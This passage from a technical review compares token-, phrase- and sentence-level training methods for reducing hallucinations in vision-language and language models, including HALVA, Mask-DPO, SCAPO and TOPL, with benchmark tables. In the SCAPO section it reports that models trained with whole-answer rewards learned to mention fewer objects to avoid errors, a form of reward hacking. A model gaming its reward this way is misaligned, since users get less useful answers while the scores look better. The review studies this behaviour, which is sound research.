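| AMBER yes-or-no questions, F1 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| MME-Hall | 648.3 | 618.3 | 606.7 | 665.0 |
| VQA-v2 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
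| TextVQA | 58.3 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 58.2 |

HALVA's descriptions covered more of the real objects than before, while those from the sequence-level methods, HA-DPO and EOS, covered fewer. HALVA did not remove more false objects than those methods. HA-DPO was 3.2 points ahead on CHAIR, although that is only about one standard error over 500 images, and EOS was well ahead on AMBER.

A shorter description has fewer chances to go wrong, and Yao (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that the probability of hallucination rises markedly towards the end of a text. EOS shortened the average CHAIR description by 21%. Sarkar and colleagues say that HALVA keeps the length of the base model's descriptions, but their examples are the 13B models. At 7B, HALVA's descriptions were 8% shorter than the base model's, and HA-DPO's were 10% shorter. Shorter descriptions may therefore account for some of the gain on CHAIR, though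 they can't explain the higher coverage.

The contrast on MME-Hall is weaker than it looks from the scores. The benchmark has 240 questions, and neither HALVA's rise nor HA-DPO's fall is distinguishable from chance in the appendix's significance tests. The gap between the two methods is about 1.6 standard errors if one treats their results as independent. HALVA's lead comes from counting (165.0 against 133.3) and colour (175.0 against 158.3), and has little to do with inventing objects, since all the models in the table scored 190 out of 200 on existence. Sarkar and colleagues also watched MME-Hall scores while choosing $\alpha$, which would tend to inflate HALVA's score.

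HA-DPO had statistically significant drops in its VQA-v2 and TextVQA scores, while HALVA had no such drops. At 13B, HALVA again kept its general abilities but improved descriptions much less. CHAIR fell from 47.2 to 45.4 for LLaVA and from 33.0 to 30.0 for VILA, and neither change was statistically significant.

### Phrase-level credit, or everything else?

HALVA differs from HA-DPO in its training pairs and KL term as well as in how it assigns credit. The ablations show that the KL term does much to preserve the model's abilities. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the 7B model drifted far from its starting point and sometimes broke down, describing a painting as "a white house with a pink house with a large white house" and so on without end. Phrase-level credit is therefore not enough by itself to protect a model's abilities. With $\alpha$ above 0.4, the model behaved much as it did before HALVA training.

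The text inside the KL term matters too. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced the old instruction data with the new correct descriptions, the sentence-level CHAIR score was 47.4 instead of 41.4. Most of the improvement of 8.6 points disappeared, with the phrase-level loss unchanged. (MME-Hall was slightly higher, at 668.3.)

The gains on yes-or-no tests came from the 1,500 yes-or-no training examples. Without them, no version of the 7B model scored above the base model's 648.3 on MME-Hall. On AMBER's questions, training on all the descriptions alone gave 74.1, against 83.4 with the yes-or-no examples added, though these figures are noisy, since training on only half of the descriptions gave 79.8. When the answer is one word, phrase-level credit is the same as answer-level credit, so the small rise on MME-Hall is almost no evidence for finer credit. The descriptions are a better test of it,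 and HALVA's advantage on them was in coverage.

Sarkar and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they trained HA-DPO on HALVA's data and tuned its learning rate and $\beta$. CHAIR's instance-level score is the share of object mentions that are false.

| | CHAIR, instance level (lower is better) | AMBER yes-or-no F1 | MME-Hall | MME (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 15.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 | 1510.7 |
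| HA-DPO, its own data | 11.0 | 78.1 | 618.3 | 1502.6 |
| HA-DPO, HALVA's data | 14.6 | 77.7 | 631.7 | 1508.9 |
| HALVA | 11.7 | 83.4 | 665.0 | 1527.0 |

On the same data, the DPA objective reduced hallucinations more than DPO did, so the data alone cannot explain HALVA's results. But the two runs differ in both the KL term and the granularity of credit. Each method also did best on pairs designed for it, and DPA could not be trained on HA-DPO's data because those descriptions have no matching phrases to compare. On MME, which tests general ability, HA-DPO trained on HALVA's data almost matched the base model, but the comparison leaves out VQA-v2 and TextVQA, where the original HA-DPO's scores had fallen. Separating the effects of the KL term and the granularity of credit would require training DPO on whole answers with HALVA's KL term and old instruction data. If that model also kept its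 scores, the KL term would be the reason.

Results on POPE, a test that asks only whether an object is in the picture, also point to a tradeoff controlled by $\alpha$. The 7B HALVA scored 84.8 with its usual settings, below the base model's 85.9 and HA-DPO's 86.9. It reached 87.1 with $\alpha = 0.005$, half the value that had produced the endless houses. Sarkar and colleagues consider POPE a poor benchmark because it covers only 79 objects and doesn't test descriptions. That criticism is fair, but the model with their best POPE score is not the one with their best scores on other benchmarks.

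### Weighting human corrections

RLHF-V comes closer to isolating credit. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the hallucinated segments in about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin, which gives a flawed answer and a corrected one that share most of their words. They then trained with a variant of DPO that replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\Big[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

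The corrected tokens $y_c$ count $\gamma = 5$ times as much as the unchanged tokens $y_u$. Unlike DPA, the method still trains on every token.

People found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers to a test of 146 prompts. Fine-tuning on an ordinary question-answering dataset reduced this to 65.1%, ordinary DPO on the corrections to 57.5%, and the weighted version to 55.5%, which is only three fewer answers than ordinary DPO. The weighted version made fewer errors about position than ordinary DPO but more about number, and both made the same share of errors about objects. Locating the mistakes seems to have mattered far more for annotation than for weighting the loss.

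The weighting adds so little because a holistic loss is already close to a local one when the two answers differ only in their errors. In DPO, the terms for the shared words before the first correction cancel exactly. The terms for the shared words after it have opposite signs and nearly the same context, so they probably cancel for the most part.

Yu and colleagues also found that 200 of their corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,000 overall rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. This suggests that finer-grained feedback works better, though the corrections also had the advantage of being edits to Muffin's own answers.

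### Letting the image choose the tokens

*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a later set of 5,000 RLHF-V pairs but discarded the annotations that mark the errors. Its method, TPO, runs the model on the original image and on a noisy copy, and takes the difference $s$ between the two raw scores for each token. This difference measures how much the token depends on the image, which should be more for "glass" than for "the". TPO maps $s$ to a reward between 0.5 and 1.5. It then divides each token's reward under the trained model by its reward under the reference model, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the token's term in the DPO loss.

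| Model | Training | AMBER yes-or-no F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | none | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| | DPO | 82.1 | 58.3 |
| | RLHF-V weighting | 78.5 | 60.4 |
| | TPO | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | none | 73.1 | 53.1 |
| | DPO | 86.9 | 51.0 |
| | RLHF-V weighting | 82.3 | 52.1 |
| | TPO | 88.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | none | 90.0 | 29.0 |
| | DPO | 90.0 | 28.1 |
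| | TPO | 89.9 | 18.8 |

The RLHF-V weighting did worse than plain DPO on both measures at both sizes. This is a second sign that extra weight on the corrected words isn't what makes the corrections useful. However, Gu and colleagues trained the weighted version with the original RLHF-V settings rather than their own.

TPO clearly beat DPO on MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions. Besides dividing the same credit more finely, TPO adds a new objective. Training raises the added term in preferred answers, where the reward grows with $s$, and lowers it in rejected answers, where the reward shrinks as $s$ grows. Both changes increase $s$, which pushes the model to rely more on the image. TPO also beat DPO when the researchers added no noise and the two images differed only by small losses in file conversion. The researchers treat this as a quirk of the code, but it suggests that some of the gain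 does not depend on how well $s$ picks out visual words.

*Fine-Grained Verifiers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FiSAO, a method that uses the model's own vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, to score how well each object word matches the image. FiSAO then uses these scores to train the model with PPO. A word earns a positive reward if it matches clearly better than the average correct object, a negative reward if it matches clearly worse than the average hallucinated one, and zero otherwise. On 5,000 images, these scores separated real objects from false ones fairly well, whereas whole-sentence scores overlapped almost completely.

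With token rewards, LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR score was 39.9, against 55.3 for PPO without them. But if this encoder's whole-sentence scores carry almost no information about hallucinations, any coarse reward built on them would fail, however credit was assigned. The result was also sensitive to the margin that defines "clearly". That margin was 10 points, and at 5 or 20 the CHAIR score went back up to 53.3 or 56.5. POVID, which applies DPO to whole answers with injected hallucinations, scored 35.2 in the same comparison.

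### Whose mistakes the model learns from

Later work gives more reason to think that where the training pairs come from matters as much as the loss. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 write several descriptions of an image using hints about its contents, and had a much larger model choose the best and worst grounded. They then trained on this pair with ordinary DPO. On Object HalBench, a test similar to CHAIR, hallucinations appeared in 51.3% of the 7B model's answers before training, compared with 41.3% for HALVA, 39.0% for HA-DPO and 4.0% for their own model. These figures do not measure coverage, but scores on general visual tests also rose. A whole-answer loss can evidently remove most of these errors when the examples are good enough.

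In *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025), false captions that reflected the model's own tendencies worked better than false captions that GPT-4o wrote using HALVA's strategy. A planted error is easy to locate, but the model might not have made that error itself.

Recent methods often combine granularities instead of choosing one. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds span-level and token-level terms to a whole-response preference loss. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) applies token-level DPO to every method it compares, so granularity cannot explain the differences between them.

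### Saying less in order to be right

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, tested finer-grained credit assignment in reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5. They used a larger model and repeated human spot checks to label 5,000 images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. A program can use these labels, called DOPA, to check any mention of those objects during training.

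Their method, SCAPO, splits an answer into clauses and uses each clause's reward directly as the advantage of its tokens. A clause with any false object gets a penalty, one with no objects gets a smaller penalty, and one with only real objects gets a reward, mostly for objects not yet mentioned. A clause that leads the model into a later error isn't penalised for it, so the credit is biased as in the earlier "profits rose by" example. The comparison methods, GRPO and its variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all give every token in an answer the same advantage. The scores below are the harmonic mean of faithfulness and coverage of real objects.

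| Training | AMBER | COCO images, original labels | COCO images, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

All three methods with whole-answer advantages made the model worse than it was without training. Long and colleagues explain that it learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer things, which is a very simple form of reward hacking. This is the largest gap in favour of finer credit among these vision-language studies. However, SCAPO also rewards each new real object and penalises empty clauses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit. A whole-answer reward with the same terms might also have stopped the model from saying less.

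The DPO row is also evidence against blaming whole-answer credit itself. DPO raised all three scores using pairs drawn from the model's own answers. However, accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%, the sort of damage that Sarkar and colleagues warned about.

Clause-level credit did little for objects that the training labels left out. Long and colleagues tested this by keeping the clause-level credit but training SCAPO with the original COCO labels, which cover fewer kinds of object. Measured against the DOPA labels, coverage rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, compared with 69.6% when the model trained on DOPA. The hallucination rate fell only from 11.8% to 11.6%, compared with 9.4% when the model trained on DOPA.

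## Ignoring misleading sentences in preference pairs

Sarkar and colleagues could penalise exact phrases because they knew where the planted errors were. When a model writes both answers in a pair freely, each answer usually mixes true and false sentences, and the preferred one just has a better mix. Ordinary DPO then makes the false sentences in the preferred answer more likely and the true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes both kinds of sentence from the loss. It also reports results for the same model trained without the mask, which makes it one of the cleaner tests of finer-grained credit assignment for factual errors.

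### Which terms survive

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over tokens, so it is also a sum over sentences. Sentence $i$ contributes

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{t \in s_i} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and the DPO margin is $m = \beta\big[\sum_i \Delta_i^w - \sum_j \Delta_j^l\big]$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if an annotator finds a hallucination in sentence $i$, and 0 if it does not. Mask-DPO keeps the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ but changes the margin to

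$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta\Big[\sum_i (1-a_i^w)\,\Delta_i^w - \sum_j a_j^l\,\Delta_j^l\Big]$$

One test question asks what a hei-tiki is. The table shows two invented answers, with invented values of $\beta\Delta$ from partway through training.

| Answer | Sentence | Correct? | DPO | Mask-DPO | $\beta\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | It is a Māori neck pendant. | yes | raise | raise | 0.1 |
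| | Carvers usually make it from green stone. | yes | raise | raise | 0.1 |
| | Normally only men wear it. | no | raise | ignore | 1.0 |
| Rejected | It comes from New Zealand. | yes | lower | ignore | −0.8 |
| | It has the shape of a bird. | no | lower | lower | 0 |
| | It is made of clay. | no | lower | lower | 0 |

So far, this model has mostly become more likely to produce a false sentence and less likely to produce a true one. Yet the ordinary margin is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the factor $c = \sigma(-m)$ that scales every update has shrunk to 0.12. The masked margin is only 0.2, which gives $c = 0.45$, so training keeps updating the model on the four remaining sentences.

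The mask also affects harmless sentences that appear in both answers. DPO both raises and lowers the probability of such a sentence, and the two effects roughly cancel. Mask-DPO only raises it, which is desirable for a true fact but less so for an empty phrase.

### How ANAH-v2 labels a sentence

The labels come from a 7B-parameter annotator from *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji et al., 2024), trained to check one sentence at a time. It receives the question, the sentence and a reference document. If the sentence states nothing checkable, the annotator labels it "No Fact". Otherwise, it extracts the relevant parts of the document and uses them to label the sentence "No Hallucination", "Contradictory" or "Unverifiable". Mask-DPO treats "No Fact" and "No Hallucination" as correct and the other two as hallucinations, so a true statement that the document omits counts as a hallucination.

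The annotator first learned from about 12,000 sentences that people had labelled with GPT-4's help. It then labelled answers from 13 more models, learned from those labels, and repeated the process on new topics until the dataset reached 822,520 sentences. In each round, it labelled each sentence several times and took the majority vote. Its final accuracy on a test set was 89.55%, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. Some of its mistakes may only confuse the two kinds of hallucination, which doesn't affect the mask. On HaluEval, a dataset from another group, its accuracy was 81.54%.

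### With and without the mask

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected answer. The test set had 177 questions on topics that did not appear in training. Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the results, so they added a second evaluator, FactScore, which breaks an answer into individual facts and checks each one.

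| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | ANAH-v2 score | Correct facts per answer | Incorrect facts per answer | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 5.95 | 21.29 | 19.43% |
| DPO | 446.6 | 206.0 | 68.44% | 5.71 | 18.98 | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 5.90 | 18.59 | 25.56% |

The mask added 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 on FactScore, in each case about half of what plain DPO had already gained. With a third of the training data (one question per topic instead of three), Mask-DPO scored 69.03% on ANAH-v2, about the same as plain DPO with the full set. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since training on two random halves of the data gave similar scores, 70.60% and 71.11%.

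Both methods had the same sentence judgements available, so the difference comes from how the loss used them. However, masking is confounded with update strength, because removing terms from the margin tends to keep $c$ larger for longer, which makes the updates stronger at the same settings. Gu and colleagues do not report whether plain DPO would catch up with a different $\beta$ or more training.

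It is also unclear how much more information the trained model's answers contain. ANAH-v2 counted 19% more correct sentences after training, but FactScore counted no more correct facts. Sentences that say nothing factual may explain part of the difference. In the published example, the trained model ends its answer with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!" That sentence contains no checkable fact, so ANAH-v2 should count it as correct, and the mask would never penalise it.

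The choice of training pairs mattered at least as much as the mask. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote the answers, Mask-DPO scored only 59.43% on ANAH-v2, well below the score of plain DPO trained on Llama's own answers. Letting Llama see the reference document while writing the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, cut the score to 39.43%, lower than with no training. Even reducing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, from 0.8 to 0.5 lowered the score to 67.96%.

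### Fewer errors and fewer facts

Gu and colleagues then tested the model on 183 requests for biographies, a task absent from its training data. This test did not include a model trained with plain DPO on the same pairs. The closest comparison is FactTune, an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs chosen by FactScore.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | FactScore |
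|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |

A gain of nine points on an unfamiliar task is impressive, given that *Beyond Under-Alignment* found that preference tuning for factuality usually helps very little on new datasets or even hurts. But the biographies lost more than a quarter of their correct facts. A likely cause, described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), is that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and DPO learns to produce much shorter answers.

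Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much detail the reader wants. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes F1@K, a measure that combines the share of facts that are correct with the number of correct facts, up to a target of $K$. For $K = 20$, the averages in the table give roughly 0.45 for the untrained model, 0.51 for FactTune and 0.48 for Mask-DPO. For $K = 12$, Mask-DPO scores slightly higher than FactTune.

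The effects on general ability were mixed. Scores rose on GSM8K (school mathematics, 84.9% to 86.2%) and GPQA (graduate-level science, 26.8% to 31.8%), and fell slightly on two programming tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 47.7%. MATH has thousands of problems, so that drop is probably not due to chance. There are no results for plain DPO on these tests, so we cannot tell whether masking protects or harms other abilities.

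### The reward already inside DPO

One reply is that DPO needs no mask because it works out which tokens deserve credit by itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token as an implicit reward. These rewards add up to the answer's side of the DPO margin. If some true token-level reward $r$ lies behind people's preferences, the optimal model satisfies

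$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $V^*$ is the value still to come under the optimal policy, including the KL penalty. This is the potential-based shaping from the toxicity experiment, with $V^*$ as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward in this form without changing the preferences it implies.

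To illustrate, they trained a 2.8B-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards identified both errors and were largely unchanged for the other words. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative example, and the model had the original post in its prompt for comparison.

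The implicit reward does not necessarily identify factual errors, because the loss depends only on each answer's total reward. Moving reward from one token to another within an answer does not change the loss unless it also changes the totals in other training pairs. The reward also reflects whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, which may be tone or length. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that such rewards rely heavily on superficial token-level cues.

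Even a perfect implicit reward might not identify the false words. In the earlier "profits rose by" example, $V^*$ drops at "by", so most of the penalty falls on that word and the invented number gets an implicit reward near zero. The implicit reward assigns credit sensibly here, but it would not be a good way to locate the error.

*Se-DPO* (2026) shows that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards also change during training. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) introduced SePO, which uses the implicit rewards of one DPO-trained model to choose which tokens another model should learn from. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, SePO scored 58.45% on ANAH-v2, ten points below plain DPO. They suspect that the first model's rewards were inaccurate here because it had been trained on other tasks. The mask experiment is more direct evidence that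 plain DPO doesn't reliably find the false sentences, since labelling them should have added little if it did.

### What is token-level about Token-level DPO

Despite its name, the method that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, propose has no labels for tokens. It starts from the same preferences between whole answers and keeps the ordinary DPO margin $m$. It then adds a comparison of how far the model has drifted from the reference model along each answer:

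$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta\,[D(y^l) - D(y^w)]\big), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

$D$ has the same form as the KL term in HALVA's loss. In the main version, training treats $D(y^w)$ as a constant, so the new term only limits drift along the rejected answer, where Zeng and colleagues found that DPO drifts faster. On a set of dialogues, the new term raised alignment accuracy from 59.43% to 67.33% and made the model's answers more varied, but neither measure tests whether the answers are factually correct.

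A tighter KL constraint can still affect factuality indirectly. Token-level DPO scored 70.95% on Gu and colleagues' test, 2.5 points above plain DPO. It produced more correct sentences than Mask-DPO (704 against 548) but also more incorrect ones (284 against 161).

### What a mask leaves in place

Suppose a preferred answer says: "Howard Florey discovered penicillin in 1928. He shared the 1945 Nobel Prize for his work on it." The first sentence is false, because Alexander Fleming made the discovery, but the second is true. Mask-DPO ignores the first sentence and raises the probability of the second. The first sentence stays in the context when that probability is computed, so the model is trained to continue smoothly from a mistake. *EAVer* (2026), which uses masking to train a fact-checking agent, also distinguishes masking, which changes the positions that contribute to the loss, from deleting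 the surrounding text.

The opposite problem arises in rejected answers, where a true sentence can lead the model to write a false one but receive no penalty. *ANAH* (2024) found that hallucinations accumulate as an answer goes on, so such links between sentences matter. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a partial remedy from another field. It compares two candidates for each segment after the same preferred beginning, so neither starts from a worse context. Using this method for factual answers would require generating new candidates at every step, and the shared beginning would still have to be true.

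Masking does not guarantee that true sentences become more likely. DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, and *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that the loss does not stop individual preferred tokens from losing probability. The masked loss has the same weakness, because the gap can widen while true sentences become less likely if the false ones lose probability faster. Masking also cannot flag omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to label.

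Gu and colleagues expect masks over clauses or phrases to work better than masks over sentences, but they had no annotator that could label such small units. No one seems to have directly compared mask sizes on the same factual pairs yet. *SDPO* (2025) compares segments of different lengths, but for agents in social conversations. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) weights individual tokens by estimated risk and improves on DPO by 8.3 points on both a mathematics test and a safety test. However, TLRS-DPO also changes several other parts of the training, and neither test measures factual errors.

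Another approach keeps the loss unchanged and makes the pairs differ only in the important details, as in the phrase-level pairs for images. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for regulatory documents. With ordinary rejected answers, the average gradient on the important details was only 1.12 times that on other tokens. Minimal edits concentrated the training on those details. Without the minimal edits, the rate of detail errors rose from 0.11 to 0.15.

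## Supervised training on words labelled right or wrong

DPO, with or without a mask, learns from pairs of answers. When the words of a single text are already labelled right or wrong, a simpler option is supervised fine-tuning that treats the wrong words differently from the right ones. Researchers tried versions of this well before DPO existed.

### Pushing chosen tokens down

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added to the ordinary fine-tuning loss a second term that lowers the probability of a chosen set of tokens $C_t$ at each position:

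$$L_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

If a token in $C_t$ has probability $p$, the new term gives it the weight $-\alpha p/(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is −9 at $p = 0.9$ and −0.11 at $p = 0.1$. The weight approaches zero as the token becomes less likely, whereas a constant weight of −1 on a stored text would keep lowering the token's log-probability indefinitely.

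Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, so they put words that had already appeared into $C_t$. The share of repeated four-word sequences in the model's continuations fell from 44.2% to 28.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. They then penalised repeated phrases in continuations the model had written itself. They call this version "sequence-level", although it still penalises single tokens. Used alone for only 1,500 updates, the sequence-level version cut repetition to 13.7%, and added to the first version, it cut repetition to 5.8%. This result fits the pattern from the image and factuality studies, where a model often learned most from its own mistakes, although the two versions also differ in how they choose which tokens to penalise.

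### Skipping the examples that surprise the model

Unlikelihood training needs a list of tokens to penalise. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposes a method that tries to find bad training data without any labels, where bad data means reference texts with facts that the source lacks. For example, one news headline in the Gigaword dataset says that a Microsoft upgrade arrives on Thursday, but the article text given to the model mentions no day. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained new facts. The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for those that followed from the article.

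The method therefore trains normally for a while and then skips any example whose loss is above a cutoff, giving all its tokens a weight of zero. The cutoff is set to drop a fixed share of the data (60% for Gigaword). Crowd workers rated its headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training and 3.63 for human-written ones. But the 3.79 also depends on a filter at generation time, which samples many headlines and picks from the most probable ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

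Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that loss truncation often fails because a high loss is a poor sign of a false statement. They fine-tuned BART, an older summarization model, on five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. In one of them, the Cochrane medical reviews, summaries often give a date up to which the evidence is current. The source text omits this date, so models trained on these summaries learn to make up dates. Before fine-tuning, BART's loss was no higher on reference texts with such unsupported details than on those without them. After one pass over the data, it was higher (0.651 against 0.437 for Cochrane), but the two groups' losses overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

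Most words in a summary do not name a date, number, person or place, so these words dominate the average loss. The difference between supported and unsupported words was much clearer among names and numbers alone, where the average loss in Cochrane was 1.592 for unsupported ones and 0.331 for supported ones. The earlier *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) similarly reports that averaging over all tokens makes factual and nonfactual summaries harder to distinguish, and that dropping individual high-loss tokens made summaries more factual.

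Flores and Cohan's own version ranks examples by the loss on their names and numbers, but it still drops the whole example. They also tried cleaning the data directly by finding names and numbers that were missing from the source, then removing either the sentence that contained one or the entire example. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one unsupported name or number.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers | Sentences removed | Examples removed |
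|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Finer judgement helped on Cochrane and ASSET and hurt slightly on the other three datasets. The gain on Cochrane was large, but the summaries' overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) fell from 37.6 to 21.8 and a separate measure of faithfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.446. The two kinds of truncation also used different cutoffs on ASSET, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

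On XSum the assumption fails even for single words, as unsupported names had a *lower* loss than supported ones (0.946 against 1.354). The version of BART in these experiments had already been trained on XSum, so it had probably learned to give the unsupported names high probability. Using a model's own loss as a label has this weakness in general. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about newer token-weighting methods, noting that probability or loss alone can't reliably separate difficult steps from noisy ones.

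The last two columns are closer to a test of credit, because both cleaning methods use the same check and differ in how much text they discard. Removing only the sentence that fails the check, rather than the whole example, worked far better on CNN/DailyMail and better on ASSET and MedEasi. XSum's summaries are one sentence long, so the two methods are almost identical on that dataset. On Cochrane, removing whole examples worked better, even though it left only 245 of the 3,568. But removing sentences also shortens the summaries that the model imitates, so brevity may explain some of the gain.

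Another option is to leave the text intact and give zero weight to only the unsupported words. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) did this on XSum with an automatic error detector, and the resulting model was more factual than its competitors, including one trained with loss truncation. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) had used token labels from a detector in a similar way to improve translation between languages with little training data.

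### Training a classifier and throwing it away

All these losses act on the probability of the next token. TOPL, the method introduced in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), instead trains a language model to classify each word of a text as faithful or corrupted. It then discards the classifier and uses the altered model to write summaries.

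The labels come from FAVA, a dataset that Mishra, Asai and colleagues built to train a model that finds and corrects errors (*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, 2024). ChatGPT rewrote about 30,000 Wikipedia passages in other genres, such as blog posts and tweets, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors one at a time. Another 5,000 examples came from question-answer pairs. The errors include wrong names, reversed relations, contradictions, invented entities, opinions and unverifiable claims. People who checked 50 of the passages rated the errors 1.36 out of 2 for realism, where 1 means that at least half the errors in a passage were realistic.

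In TOPL's training data, 32.8% of tokens are labelled "corrupted", roughly twelve times the rate of natural hallucination that Li and colleagues measured in financial answers. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem with less artificial errors, whose labels are so sparse that a detector learns to classify nearly everything as correct.

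TOPL reads the source document and the corrupted text with an existing model, such as Qwen3-8B. The model's original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts small additions to them called LoRA adapters. Partway up the model, after layer 30 of 36, a new output called a head converts the internal state at each token into a probability $p_k$ that the token is faithful. With $z_k = 1$ for a faithful token and 0 for a corrupted one, the loss is

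$$L = -\sum_k \big[z_k \log p_k + (1 - z_k)\log(1 - p_k)\big]$$

This formula contains no next-token probabilities. The model classifies a word it has already read as right or wrong, without predicting a replacement. After training, Huang and colleagues remove the head, merge the adapters into the model's weights, and generate text through the original output layer.

The adapters are the reason this can affect what the model writes. An adapted layer turns an internal state $h$ into

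$$h' = Wh + s\sum_{i=1}^{4} v_i\,(c_i^\top h)$$

where $W$ is the original weight matrix and $s$ is a constant. Each $c_i$ measures how strongly the state points in some direction, and the corresponding $v_i$ is added in proportion. Suppose that training finds a $c_1$ that responds to words in conflict with the document. The layer will then shift the state along $v_1$ whenever such a word appears, which helps the classifier. After the classifier is gone the shift remains, and the later layers still use the shifted state to predict the next word. Nothing in the loss requires the shift to favour faithful words, so whether it does is an empirical question.

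Huang and colleagues looked for evidence in both halves of the adapters. They first tested how well the $c_i$ directions separated faithful tokens from corrupted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TOPL averaged 0.754, against 0.627 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.626 for DPO and 0.606 for a version of TOPL that labels whole summaries. TOPL's lead is to be expected, because it is the only one of the four trained to make this distinction for individual tokens.

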